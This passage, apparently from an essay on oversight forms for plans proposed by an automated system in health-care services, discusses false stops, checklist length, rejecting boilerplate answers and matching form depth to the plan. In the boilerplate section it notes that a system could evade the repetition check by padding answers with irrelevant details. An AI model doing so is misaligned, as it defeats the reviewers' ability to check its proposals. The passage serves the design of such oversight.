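One reason to worry about stopping good plans is that errors add up as a form gets longer. If each line wrongly stops a harmless plan 1% of the time, independently of the others, a form with 10 lines stops 9.6% of harmless plans and a form with 40 lines stops 33%. One crude checker that Fox and colleagues tested flagged any note that didn't fully cover about 62 unfiltered facts. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

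But a useful list doesn't have to be that long. On the same pairs of notes, a list of about 39 facts was as good as one of 62 at telling the complete note from the flawed one. In another comparison, a checklist of about 25 items did much worse than the list of 62, though the two checkers also differed in other ways. The results suggest that a list should cover the important subjects and nothing else.

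Boilerplate comes from how proposers answer, so the form should require answers that would be false in another plan. For example, a proposer should write "Night care at the second clinic will end, and 1,200 patients rely on it" rather than "Some patients may experience changes in access", which would fit almost any merger. Software can compare each answer with those the system gave in its last hundred plans and send back any that are repeated. A system could get round this by adding irrelevant details, so the comparison would remove only the most obvious boilerplate.

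The authority can also match the form to the plan. New wording for appointment reminders might need a single line, while any change to a clinic's hours, staff or location would need the full form. Facts about the plan should decide which form applies, not the proposer's opinion of how serious the effects are. Even a factual rule needs an exception for unusual dangers, since the Macondo well got the lightest environmental review because of its type of action. Collecting comments takes weeks, so the authority could reserve that step for plans that withdraw a service. The automated checks take much less work, though someone would still have to assemble the records.

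Finally, the authority should delete any line that has never changed a decision in several hundred plans, because it is probably wasting everyone's time. It should still keep lines about rare disasters, because several hundred plans without a disaster would be weak evidence that those lines are unnecessary.
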